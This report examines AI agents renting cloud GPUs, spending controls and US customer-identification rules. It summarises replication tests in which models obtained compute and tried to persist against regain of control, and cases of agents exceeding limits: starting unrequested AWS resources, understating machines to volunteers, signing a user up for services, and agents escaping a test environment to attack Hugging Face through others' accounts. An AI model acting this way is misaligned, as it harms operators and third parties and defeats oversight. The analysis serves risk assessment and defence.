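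Verification can also fail on the seller's side. If the agent rents through a reseller, the reseller might check the certificate while the company that owns the GPUs never sees it. Sellers that attract customers with a quick purchase also have a commercial reason not to ask for it. A voluntary scheme would then mostly cover careful sellers and operators with nothing to hide.

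## What agents have done when they could obtain computers

Evidence of what agents do when they can rent computers comes from tests, in which researchers give models simulated cloud providers, and from incidents in which an agent spent real money. The tests mostly measure ability. Most of the incidents involve carelessness, and the best documented one happened at AWS rather than at a GPU cloud.

### A test that includes renting machines

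Safety researchers worry that an AI system might copy itself onto other computers and keep the copies running without human help, which they call autonomous replication. A system can't do this without computers to run on, so tests of autonomous replication include obtaining them. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, which the UK government body released in 2025, covers four abilities:

- Obtaining resources, meaning money or computing power.
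- Obtaining weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from the place where its developer keeps them.
- Setting up a working copy on a new machine.
- Keeping access to that machine while people try to regain control.

The Institute divided these abilities into 20 families of tasks. Its announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. In one family, the agent had to sign up for an AWS account, with simulated checks by email and text message. Another task was to create a bitcoin wallet and send a transaction. The agents worked in a closed environment that used imitations of real cloud providers and payment companies where possible.

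The Institute tested seven models. In 15 of the 20 task families, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that standard in 9 families. If each try is independent, a model needs only about a 7 percent success rate per try to reach that standard.

Whether an agent gets ten tries in practice depends on the step. It can usually repeat a failed request for a machine without penalty, but Runpod blocks a payment method after the third failed attempt. A model with a 7 percent success rate would have about a one in five chance of succeeding within three tries.

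The models were good at many of a renter's tasks, such as navigating providers' websites, choosing machines of a suitable size and handling cryptocurrency payments. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They had more trouble taking weights from realistically defended systems and setting up copies that would keep running. They failed completely at a simple know-your-customer (KYC) check.

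### The identity check that a renter may never meet

The AI Security Institute concluded that models would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system without a person's help. This matters most for an agent that has no operator, or is hiding from one, because it would need its own bank account or card.

An agent with a company card is in a different position, because the bank has already verified the company's identity. Lambda, Runpod and Vast.ai don't list an identity document among the steps for a new renter. A model from 2025 could therefore have failed every identity check in the test and still rented eight H100s from Lambda with its operator's card. CoreWeave would have been harder, because its sales team approves each organization. None of the example tasks the Institute published resembles that review.

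The Institute also expected later models to do much better on the identity check, so operators and regulators shouldn't assume that current models still fail it.

### How quickly the scores rose

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks results on 11 of the 20 families over time. The best model from early 2023 had an average success rate below 5 percent. By the summer of 2025, two models had average success rates above 60 percent. These averages can't be compared directly with the earlier count of 15 families out of 20.

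The models still did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at setting up copies and keeping access to machines. The Institute warned that the tasks are simplified and that success in them doesn't guarantee success in the real world. A system trying to replicate would also have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If it had a 60 percent chance of success at each of the four stages, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four about 13 percent of the time.

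That calculation is less reassuring when an agent rents GPUs for an ordinary job, because the agent needs to complete only the first stage, where models do best, and doesn't need to hide. If its operator has already opened an account and added credit, it doesn't need to sign up either.

Some of the failures may not have been due to a lack of ability. The AI Security Institute found that models sometimes reported finishing a task without having done anything, or gave up early despite instructions to continue. Others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to go on, or skipped parts that seemed unethical. The scores may understate what the models of 2025 could do, and today's models are considerably more capable.

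*RepliBench* gives the agent instructions about what to obtain, so its results don't show whether the agent would try to obtain computers unasked. The AI Security Institute said in its report on trends that there was not yet evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Evidence of what agents do on their own initiative has to come from how people have used them.

### How an agent ran up a bill on DN42

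DN42 is a private network where volunteers practice the techniques that internet providers use to connect their networks. On May 9, 2026, an account that described itself as a friendly AI agent asked DN42's administrators to register it so that it could index the network. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes what happened next from a volunteer's point of view.

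The agent wrote that its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories, the shared folders where DN42 keeps its registrations. It also said it had a deadline the following week, when its AWS key would expire. The volunteers pointed it to the registration guide and told it to ask its owner for permission to write code.

According to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post written with AI assistance, the operator agreed. The agent then proposed scanning DN42's entire address range every hour from five AWS machines. It repeatedly told the volunteers that the machines were already running and using up credit.

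The agent had waited for permission to write code because its instructions required it, but there is no sign that it waited for permission to start the machines.

The machines could never have finished the job. The range contains 2<sup>120</sup> addresses, or about a trillion trillion trillion. One volunteer estimated that scanning a single standard block of addresses would take around a thousand years, even at the 100 gigabits per second the agent planned to use, and the range has about 72 quadrillion such blocks. If AWS had refused the agent's request, the operator would have lost nothing of value. The volunteers would have been better off, since many had connections of 1 gigabit per second or less, which the scan could have overwhelmed.

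Once the volunteers had decided that the agent was malicious, they quietly agreed to waste its operator's money, both on the AI model and on AWS. They gave it pointless work, such as building a website that listed each participant's "happiness level". It is unclear how much this added to the AWS bill, but strangers who can talk to an agent may be able to influence what it spends, which is relevant to insurers.

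After about 24 hours, the operator shut the agent down, writing "the cost too high and much charges on card". Within about an hour, someone claiming to be the operator wrote to DN42's mailing list, put the cost at $6,531.30 and asked for cryptocurrency donations, which the volunteers refused to give.

### What the operator paid for

Logan Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents, reports that the operator later said AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894. The operator blamed CloudFormation, an AWS tool that creates a set of resources from a template. The agent had used the same template many times, each time creating another set of machines, load balancers (which divide traffic among machines) and Lambda functions (small programs that AWS runs on request).

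The numbers support this explanation. A bill of $6,531 over 24 hours averages $272 an hour, which would be about $54 per machine if it had all come from five machines. Runpod charges $35.12 an hour for eight H100s, and the agent's machines had no GPUs, so something else must have added most of the cost. One volunteer complained about agents starting "30 aws servers", which would be six copies of the set of five, though this may have been an exaggeration.

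The agent had told the volunteers about only five machines. An operator who tracked spending through its messages would have misjudged the bill, so the provider's list of running resources is a better source.

The evidence for the sum is weak. As Kelly points out, the original request is behind a login, and the email is missing from the mailing list's public archive. The only other sources are Lan Tian's account and the operator's own statements. One volunteer suspected a scam from the beginning, and an appeal for cryptocurrency fits that suspicion. But someone who invented a bill to collect donations would have little reason to report later that it had fallen by 71 percent. An insurer could use the case to illustrate how such a loss happens, but shouldn't treat $6,531 as an audited figure.

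### What other limits would have allowed

The agent couldn't have built the same system at Runpod, but the default limit there of $80 per hour gives a useful comparison:

| Bill or limit | Average per hour | Total over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Original AWS bill | $272 | $6,531 |
| AWS bill after the reduction | $79 | $1,894 |
| Spending at Runpod's default limit for the whole day | $80 | $1,920 |
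| Prepaid balance of $500 with no top-ups | $21 | $500 |

The default limit would have prevented about 70 percent of the original bill. The remainder happens to be almost exactly what AWS eventually charged. The prepaid balance would have prevented more of the bill, because $500 would have run out in less than two hours at the agent's average rate of spending.

An agent that leaves AWS may still face spending limits. Going by the original bill, this agent spent money at AWS more than three times as fast as Runpod's default limit would have allowed.

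AWS Budgets can warn a customer about high charges or automatically block new resources once spending reaches a threshold, but it updates its spending data at most three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. Between updates, an operator could have spent another $2,200 to $3,300 at the agent's average rate, or $640 to $960 at $80 an hour.

Quotas and permission rules work immediately, because AWS checks them when it receives a request. The five machines needed 240 vCPUs in total, so a quota of exactly 240 would have let the agent start all five, but AWS would have refused the first duplicate. That quota wouldn't have covered the extra load balancers and Lambda functions, which are not virtual machines. Kelly adds that a quota also doesn't account for how much the agent has already spent on its current task. Even so, a quota close to what the job needed would have helped much more than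 the high one the account must have had.

The expiry date on the agent's AWS key did little to limit the loss. If the agent had kept spending at the same rate for a week, the bill would have been about $45,700. Afterward, the operator proposed a smaller agent with a restricted AWS key and a maximum scanning speed. The restricted key could prevent another large bill, depending on what it allowed. The speed limit would protect other people on the network, but it might not prevent a large bill because idle machines also cost money.

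It isn't known whether the operator had set up any alerts. According to Lan Tian, the operator noticed the problem because AWS had charged the card several times. The agent had access to AWS but no reported way to pay another company. It overspent by accident on AWS, where its operator had told it to work, so the case isn't evidence that agents get around quotas.

### Spending without renting machines

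Another case, like Amazon's $1.8 million job, produced a large bill that a quota on machines would not have caught. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts the case from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. A financial services company had asked an agent to correct errors in its accounts. The agent failed to fix a corrupted record and kept trying. In less than an hour it made more than 15,000 paid requests to other software, at a cost of about $50,000.

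That is more than seven times the original DN42 bill and enough to rent eight H100s for 79 days at September's market price. If the company had capped the agent's total spending at $80 per hour, the agent would have reached the cap in about six seconds.

Kelly describes the opposite gap in tools that track spending on AI models. These tools can stop an agent from making too many requests to a model, but they don't count the machines it rents. An agent that can do both needs a limit that covers both. Kelly's company sells software that checks an agent's actions before they happen, but Kelly concedes that it can't check actions that bypass it. For example, an agent with its own AWS key can contact AWS directly. Similarly, an agent with a card number and a web browser could buy from a GPU cloud without passing through the operator's AWS controls.

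### Services that nobody requested

In the DN42 case, the operator had wanted the agent to use AWS. *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) describes a user who had not. Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for AWS services, and Posta wasn't sure what else it had done.

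The story comes from Solo.io, which has something to promote. The company says experiences like Posta's led it to build agentdesktop, a free tool for controlling agents on employees' computers, and it is planning a commercial product based on the tool. The story is still plausible, because an agent working on someone's computer may be able to use any account that person is logged in to.

How much this case shows about account verification depends on whether the agent opened a new AWS account. If Posta already had one, the agent may only have had to turn on some new services, with the charges going to the card on file. If the agent opened a new account, it must have completed AWS's sign-up process, and the case would be a real example of the task that the AI Security Institute simulated.

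Either way, the agent obtained something its user hadn't asked for, though not necessarily against the user's wishes. An agent might reasonably think that fixing a problem includes setting up whatever the solution needs, and nobody has reported that Posta told it not to buy anything.

An employer may know even less than the user. Smith cites a March 2026 survey in which 52 percent of employees admitted using AI tools their employer hadn't approved. Okta, which sells access-management software and so has an interest in the result, commissioned the survey. But if the figure is even roughly right, many companies have agents at work whose spending they have never thought to limit.

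### When the agent doesn't pay

Spending limits only work if the agent is spending its operator's money. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026), they used other people's accounts at four services during the attack, so payment did not limit them.

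When an agent uses someone else's account, the provider records that customer as the user, applies that customer's limits, and bills them for any charges. The agent's own operator therefore can't restrict it by giving it a low quota and no money.

The incident is a poor guide to how an agent would behave when training a model for a company, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had reduced their tendency to refuse harmful requests. But the attack lasted about four and a half days, whereas the models of 2025 had struggled to keep access to machines even in simplified tests. Those older test scores would have understated what these agents could do.

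### Refused by one provider, paying another

None of these agents is reported to have paid another company for machines after a hyperscaler refused its request. AWS gave the DN42 agent what it asked for, the accounting agent didn't need machines, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face used accounts belonging to others.

This is weak evidence that agents don't work around quotas, because a successful workaround would attract little attention. The DN42 case became public because the agent asked strangers for help and the operator later asked them for money. If an agent gets a quota error, rents a GPU elsewhere for $60 and finishes the job, nobody outside the company has any reason to hear about it, and only the operator has records of both the error and the purchase.

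The lack of a public case would mean more if many agents had been in a position to do this. An agent needs a job that requires GPUs, a quota too low for that job, and a payment method that another provider accepts. Nobody has published a count of agents that meet all three conditions, but the third is probably becoming more common. The AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI models to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let an agent carry out transactions rather than only read or analyze data. The Institute relied on the publishers' descriptions and did not check that the tools worked as described.

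Researchers could use simulated services like those in *RepliBench* to test whether agents rent GPUs from another provider when a quota blocks them. They could give an agent a model to train, a cloud account with a GPU quota of zero, a payment card, and access to a second provider. The operator's instructions would not mention other providers in one version and would forbid using them in another. If agents rented GPUs only in the first version, operators could expect clear instructions to help. If agents also rented them in the second, operators would have to rely on restricting the card.

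Companies that already use agents can check their own records for signs that an agent got around a quota by renting GPUs elsewhere. The agent's logs should show any quota errors, and card or wallet statements should show payments to GPU providers. A payment soon after an error would suggest a workaround, and the agent's instructions at the time would show whether the operator had forbidden it. An insurer could ask for such a search before offering cover, although the search would miss any purchase made with an account or payment method the company didn't know about.

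## US rules on identifying cloud customers

A company can search its own records for machines that its agent rented, but an outside investigator depends on what the provider knows about the customer. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. In November 2026, the department restricted the supply of advanced chips to data centers that serve Chinese companies. Neither measure requires GPU clouds to identify everyone who rents eight H100s.

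### The 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) describes how foreign hackers rent American servers, use them to steal data or spy, and then move to new ones. The government has trouble tracking these hackers because their accounts are temporary. The bureau, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, wanted providers to know who was behind each foreign account.

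The proposal covered American companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", meaning they rent out servers on which customers run their own software and store data. CoreWeave, Lambda and Runpod all do this. Verda, which is Finnish, would have been covered only if it resold an American company's machines.

Each provider would have needed a customer identification program, meaning procedures for verifying foreign customers when they opened an account and for as long as they kept it. The 2021 presidential order behind this part of the proposal lists the records to be kept, including the customer's name and address, the source of payment (down to a cryptocurrency wallet address), and the IP address and time of each login. The identity checks had no minimum rental size, so they would have applied to a foreign customer renting a single GPU. A provider would also have had to collect enough information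 from its other customers to establish that they were American.

Foreign resellers were a particular concern because they might not record who their customers are, and American investigators may struggle to get identifying information from them through legal orders. The proposal would have required American providers to make their foreign resellers verify foreign customers too.

The rule would also have required providers to tell the department when they knew that a transaction could allow a foreign person to train a large AI model with the potential to help in cyberattacks. The report would have at least identified the person and disclosed the training run. Foreign resellers would have sent the same reports to their American suppliers, which would have passed them to the department.

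The department could also have ordered providers to block certain accounts or impose conditions on them. Such an order could have targeted a particular foreign person or a country from which many people misuse American servers. It would have covered accounts opened on a foreign person's behalf, presumably including those opened by an agent.

### What remains of the proposal

The proposal rested on two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed the first on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office, and Joe Biden signed the second in October 2023. When Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, he revoked Biden's order but not his own. The department had not yet issued a final rule.

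| What the proposal would have required | Order behind it | Revoked in January 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Providers verify foreign customers | 2021 | No |
| Providers block or restrict accounts when the department tells them to | 2021 | No |
| Foreign resellers verify their customers | 2023 | Yes |
| Providers and foreign resellers report large training runs | 2023 | Yes |

After January 2025, the basic identity check was therefore still backed by a presidential order, but the parts on foreign resellers and AI training no longer were. A proposed rule isn't binding until the department finalizes it, however, and the November 2026 rule doesn't finalize this one, because it amends the export regulations and the proposal belonged in a different part of the federal code. Insurers and regulators who need the current position can check the proposal's docket, DOC-2021-0007, for anything more recent.

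The sign-up steps at Lambda, Runpod and Vast.ai don't mention an identity document, which suggests that these companies aren't yet subject to a rule on identifying customers.

### What the industry objected to

The department had asked for comments on the 2021 order that September and received 21. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, commenters said that providers collected no standard set of information from new customers, but that most asked for an email address and a payment method. The same is broadly true of self-service GPU providers in 2026.

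Many commenters wanted the department to define a cloud provider as broadly as possible, to catch more hackers. Others wanted a narrow definition that would spare companies selling finished software or developer tools. Those who commented on foreign subsidiaries thought the rule should exclude them.

The narrow definition suits the stated purpose fairly well, because someone who rents a whole server can run almost anything on it. But it leaves a large gap if the aim is to know who uses GPUs. An agent that buys answers from a language model doesn't rent a server, so neither the agent nor its operator would need to pass an identity check.

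Most commenters worried about cost. The department accepted that compliance would cost at least some providers money, and said its standards took account of a provider's size, complexity and risk. It also offered exemptions to providers that could show they followed good practices for deterring abuse. Some commenters opposed any exemptions because hackers might use an exempt provider.

Identity checks take a larger share of small purchases. If a check cost the provider $2, it would take a fifth of the payment from a Runpod customer who deposits the $10 minimum, but only about 0.03% of the almost $6,000 that a customer would spend running eight H100s for a week. A rule with no minimum purchase size would therefore most burden the providers that serve hobbyists and students.

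Some commenters doubted that the checks would work, because skilled hackers would know how to avoid them. This is a reasonable concern about government hackers, but less so about an agent with a company card, whose operator usually has no reason to hide. For such an agent, the check would give an investigator a name and telephone number, which may be enough to get the machine shut down.

Others warned that foreign customers would switch to providers in other countries if the department restricted accounts. The department replied that it had tried to keep the cost to American businesses low. That doesn't really address the concern, because customers who dislike the paperwork can still consider a foreign GPU cloud instead of an American one.

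The hardest question is which company knows the customer. CoreWeave could verify an AI company that rents its machines, but it has no contact with the people who use that company's products. On Vast.ai, only the platform could sensibly check renters' identities, because hosts know little about them. The proposal dealt with resale by treating American resellers as providers and making American suppliers responsible for foreign resellers. That works for companies that resell servers, but it doesn't cover the users of an AI company that rents servers and sells its models' output.

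### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For years, export controls mostly did not apply to cloud computing. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to an opinion BIS issued in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to the export regulations. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip without a license could therefore rent one in another country.

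The Biden administration tried to address part of this in January 2025 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule added a "red flag", a sign that a company should look more closely at a deal, for cloud providers that helped certain foreign companies train advanced AI models. The government never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the new rule. The stated aim is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips.

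According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the data center will give certain companies access to a significant amount of computing power. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule regulates the supply of the chips, not the rental of computing power. The bureau decides applications case by case. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking.

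A data center may also need a license if it takes on such customers after receiving its chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers this change of use even when the chips' current holder took no part in the original sale.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says data centers and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must check for direct and indirect ownership or control by people and companies in the listed countries. A Singapore company with a Singapore bank card could therefore fall under the rule if its parent company is in Shanghai, and neither the card nor an email address would reveal the parent.

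Chip exporters already had a similar duty. In guidance from May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded them that the license requirement for advanced chips can depend on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A legal commentary on Mondaq advised exporters to find out who owns a customer before shipping. The November rule extends this check to the data center's own customers.

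The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Data centers that were already serving covered companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so the details may change.

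The license requirement doesn't apply to the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

The rule is also limited to chip exports from the United States, shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A GPU cloud that buys chips in the United States and installs them in Texas does none of these, so the rule doesn't appear to affect rentals there.

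### How many GPUs the threshold allows

The rule treats more than 12,000,000 TPP as significant. TPP stands for total processing performance, the measure of chip computing power in US export controls. To calculate it, one multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia rates the SXM version of the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

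989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3

A data center can therefore provide up to 758 H100s without passing the threshold. Renting that many would cost about $60,000 a day at September's market price. It takes fewer of the newer chips to pass the threshold. By the same calculation, a B200 has about 36,000 TPP, so 334 are enough.

A customer with a default self-service account cannot get close to this threshold. Runpod's default spend limit covers 18 H100s, which come to about 285,000 TPP, or 2.4 percent of the threshold. At Runpod's lower prices, the same limit might cover 40 H100s, or about 5 percent. Reaching the threshold would take 759 H100s, and renting that many at Runpod's list price would require a limit almost 42 times as high as the default. A customer with a limit that high would probably have spoken to someone at the provider already.

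A small rental might still count toward a larger total. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the threshold in terms of computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". If the rule adds up the computing power supplied to all of a data center's covered customers, 43 customers with 18 H100s each would together pass the threshold. The total can also include several data centers if they share work and data as a single system. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on both the threshold and how the rule adds up computing power.

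A GPU cloud with data centers abroad would then have a reason to ask even its smallest business customers where they and their parent companies are based. This is the most likely way the rule would change sign-up for an agent. But the provider would be asking to protect its own supply of chips, so it could stop once it was sure of staying below the threshold.

### What the rules would reveal about an agent

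The test in the 2024 proposal was whether a customer was foreign, and the test in the November rule is where a company and its owners are based. Neither test distinguishes between a person and a program renting the machine. An agent has no nationality or headquarters, so a provider would have to apply both tests to the agent's operator.

Suppose an American software company lets an agent use its card, and the agent rents eight H100s from Lambda against instructions. Under the 2024 proposal, Lambda would have had to establish that the customer was American but verify nothing more. The November rule would have no effect, because the company is American and eight GPUs are about 1 percent of the threshold.

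The proposal would have been more useful if the operator were a German company. Lambda would have verified the company and kept a record of its payments and logins, so an investigator who traced an attack to one of Lambda's machines could have found the company quickly. The login records might also have suggested that software was in control, for example if they showed machines being started every few minutes through the night. But an ordinary script could leave the same records, and they could not show whether anyone at the company had approved the rental.

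The November rule would reveal less about customers. A data center that had done its due diligence could say that a customer was based in Munich and had no Chinese parent. It would not need to know which employee opened the account or what was running on the machines. The rule is also written for companies, so it isn't clear that it covers an individual who rents GPUs for personal use.

A January 2026 rule on chip exports to China requires, as one condition of export, that whoever receives the chips follow "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures", a term from banking (Federal Register, 2026). This is meant to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. An agent working for a permitted customer would pass that kind of screening, whatever it planned to do.

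The Cloud Security Act of June 2026 concerns voluntary reporting. Such reporting can help when a provider spots an attack in progress, but it doesn't require providers to find out who their customers are. An agent that pays on time for an ordinary training job would give the provider nothing to report.

### Identity checks above a compute threshold

In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme in which compute providers would check the identities only of customers who use a lot of computing power. The threshold would exempt most developers but cover the training of the most advanced models, and the government would adjust it over time. A provider can cut off a customer who rents chips, which a manufacturer cannot easily do to one who has bought them.

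The 2023 presidential order used a threshold of this kind for its reports on training runs. Until the Commerce Department chose its own figures, a model counted if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and used a very large cluster in a single data center. In H100s running at their maximum speed, the thresholds compare as follows:

| Threshold | What it measures | What it takes to reach it |
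|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule | Computing power available at one time | 759 H100s |
| 2023 order, size of the cluster | Computing power available at one time | About 101,000 H100s |
| 2023 order, size of the training run | Total operations | 18 H100s for about 178 years |

None of these would catch an agent with a default account. Adding up its accounts at several providers would hardly help, since the 20 H100s in the earlier five-provider example would still be under 3 percent of the lowest threshold. The scheme is meant to find the developers of frontier models, so this is not a flaw, but a regulator that enforced it perfectly could still learn nothing about most agents that rent GPUs.

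Small rentals can still matter. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model in the example took only two gaming GPUs, and an agent attacking other people's computers might need none.

A threshold on computing power at any one time, like a cloud quota, also doesn't account for how long a customer keeps the machines. Eight H100s running for 95 days can do about as much work as 759 running for one day, but the eight never come near the limit. A threshold on total operations would count both equally, but it would take effect only after the customer had done most of the work.

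A regulator could set the threshold much lower. At 126,000 TPP, it would apply to anyone renting eight H100s, or four B200s, for about $32 an hour. That would include the agent in these examples, along with many researchers and small companies renting one machine for an afternoon. The threshold would also become stricter as chips improved, unless the regulator kept raising it.

Even then, if a customer paid with a company card, an identity check would mostly repeat the one the bank had already done. To find out whether the company wanted the GPUs, the provider would have to call it or rely on something like a "know your agent" certificate.
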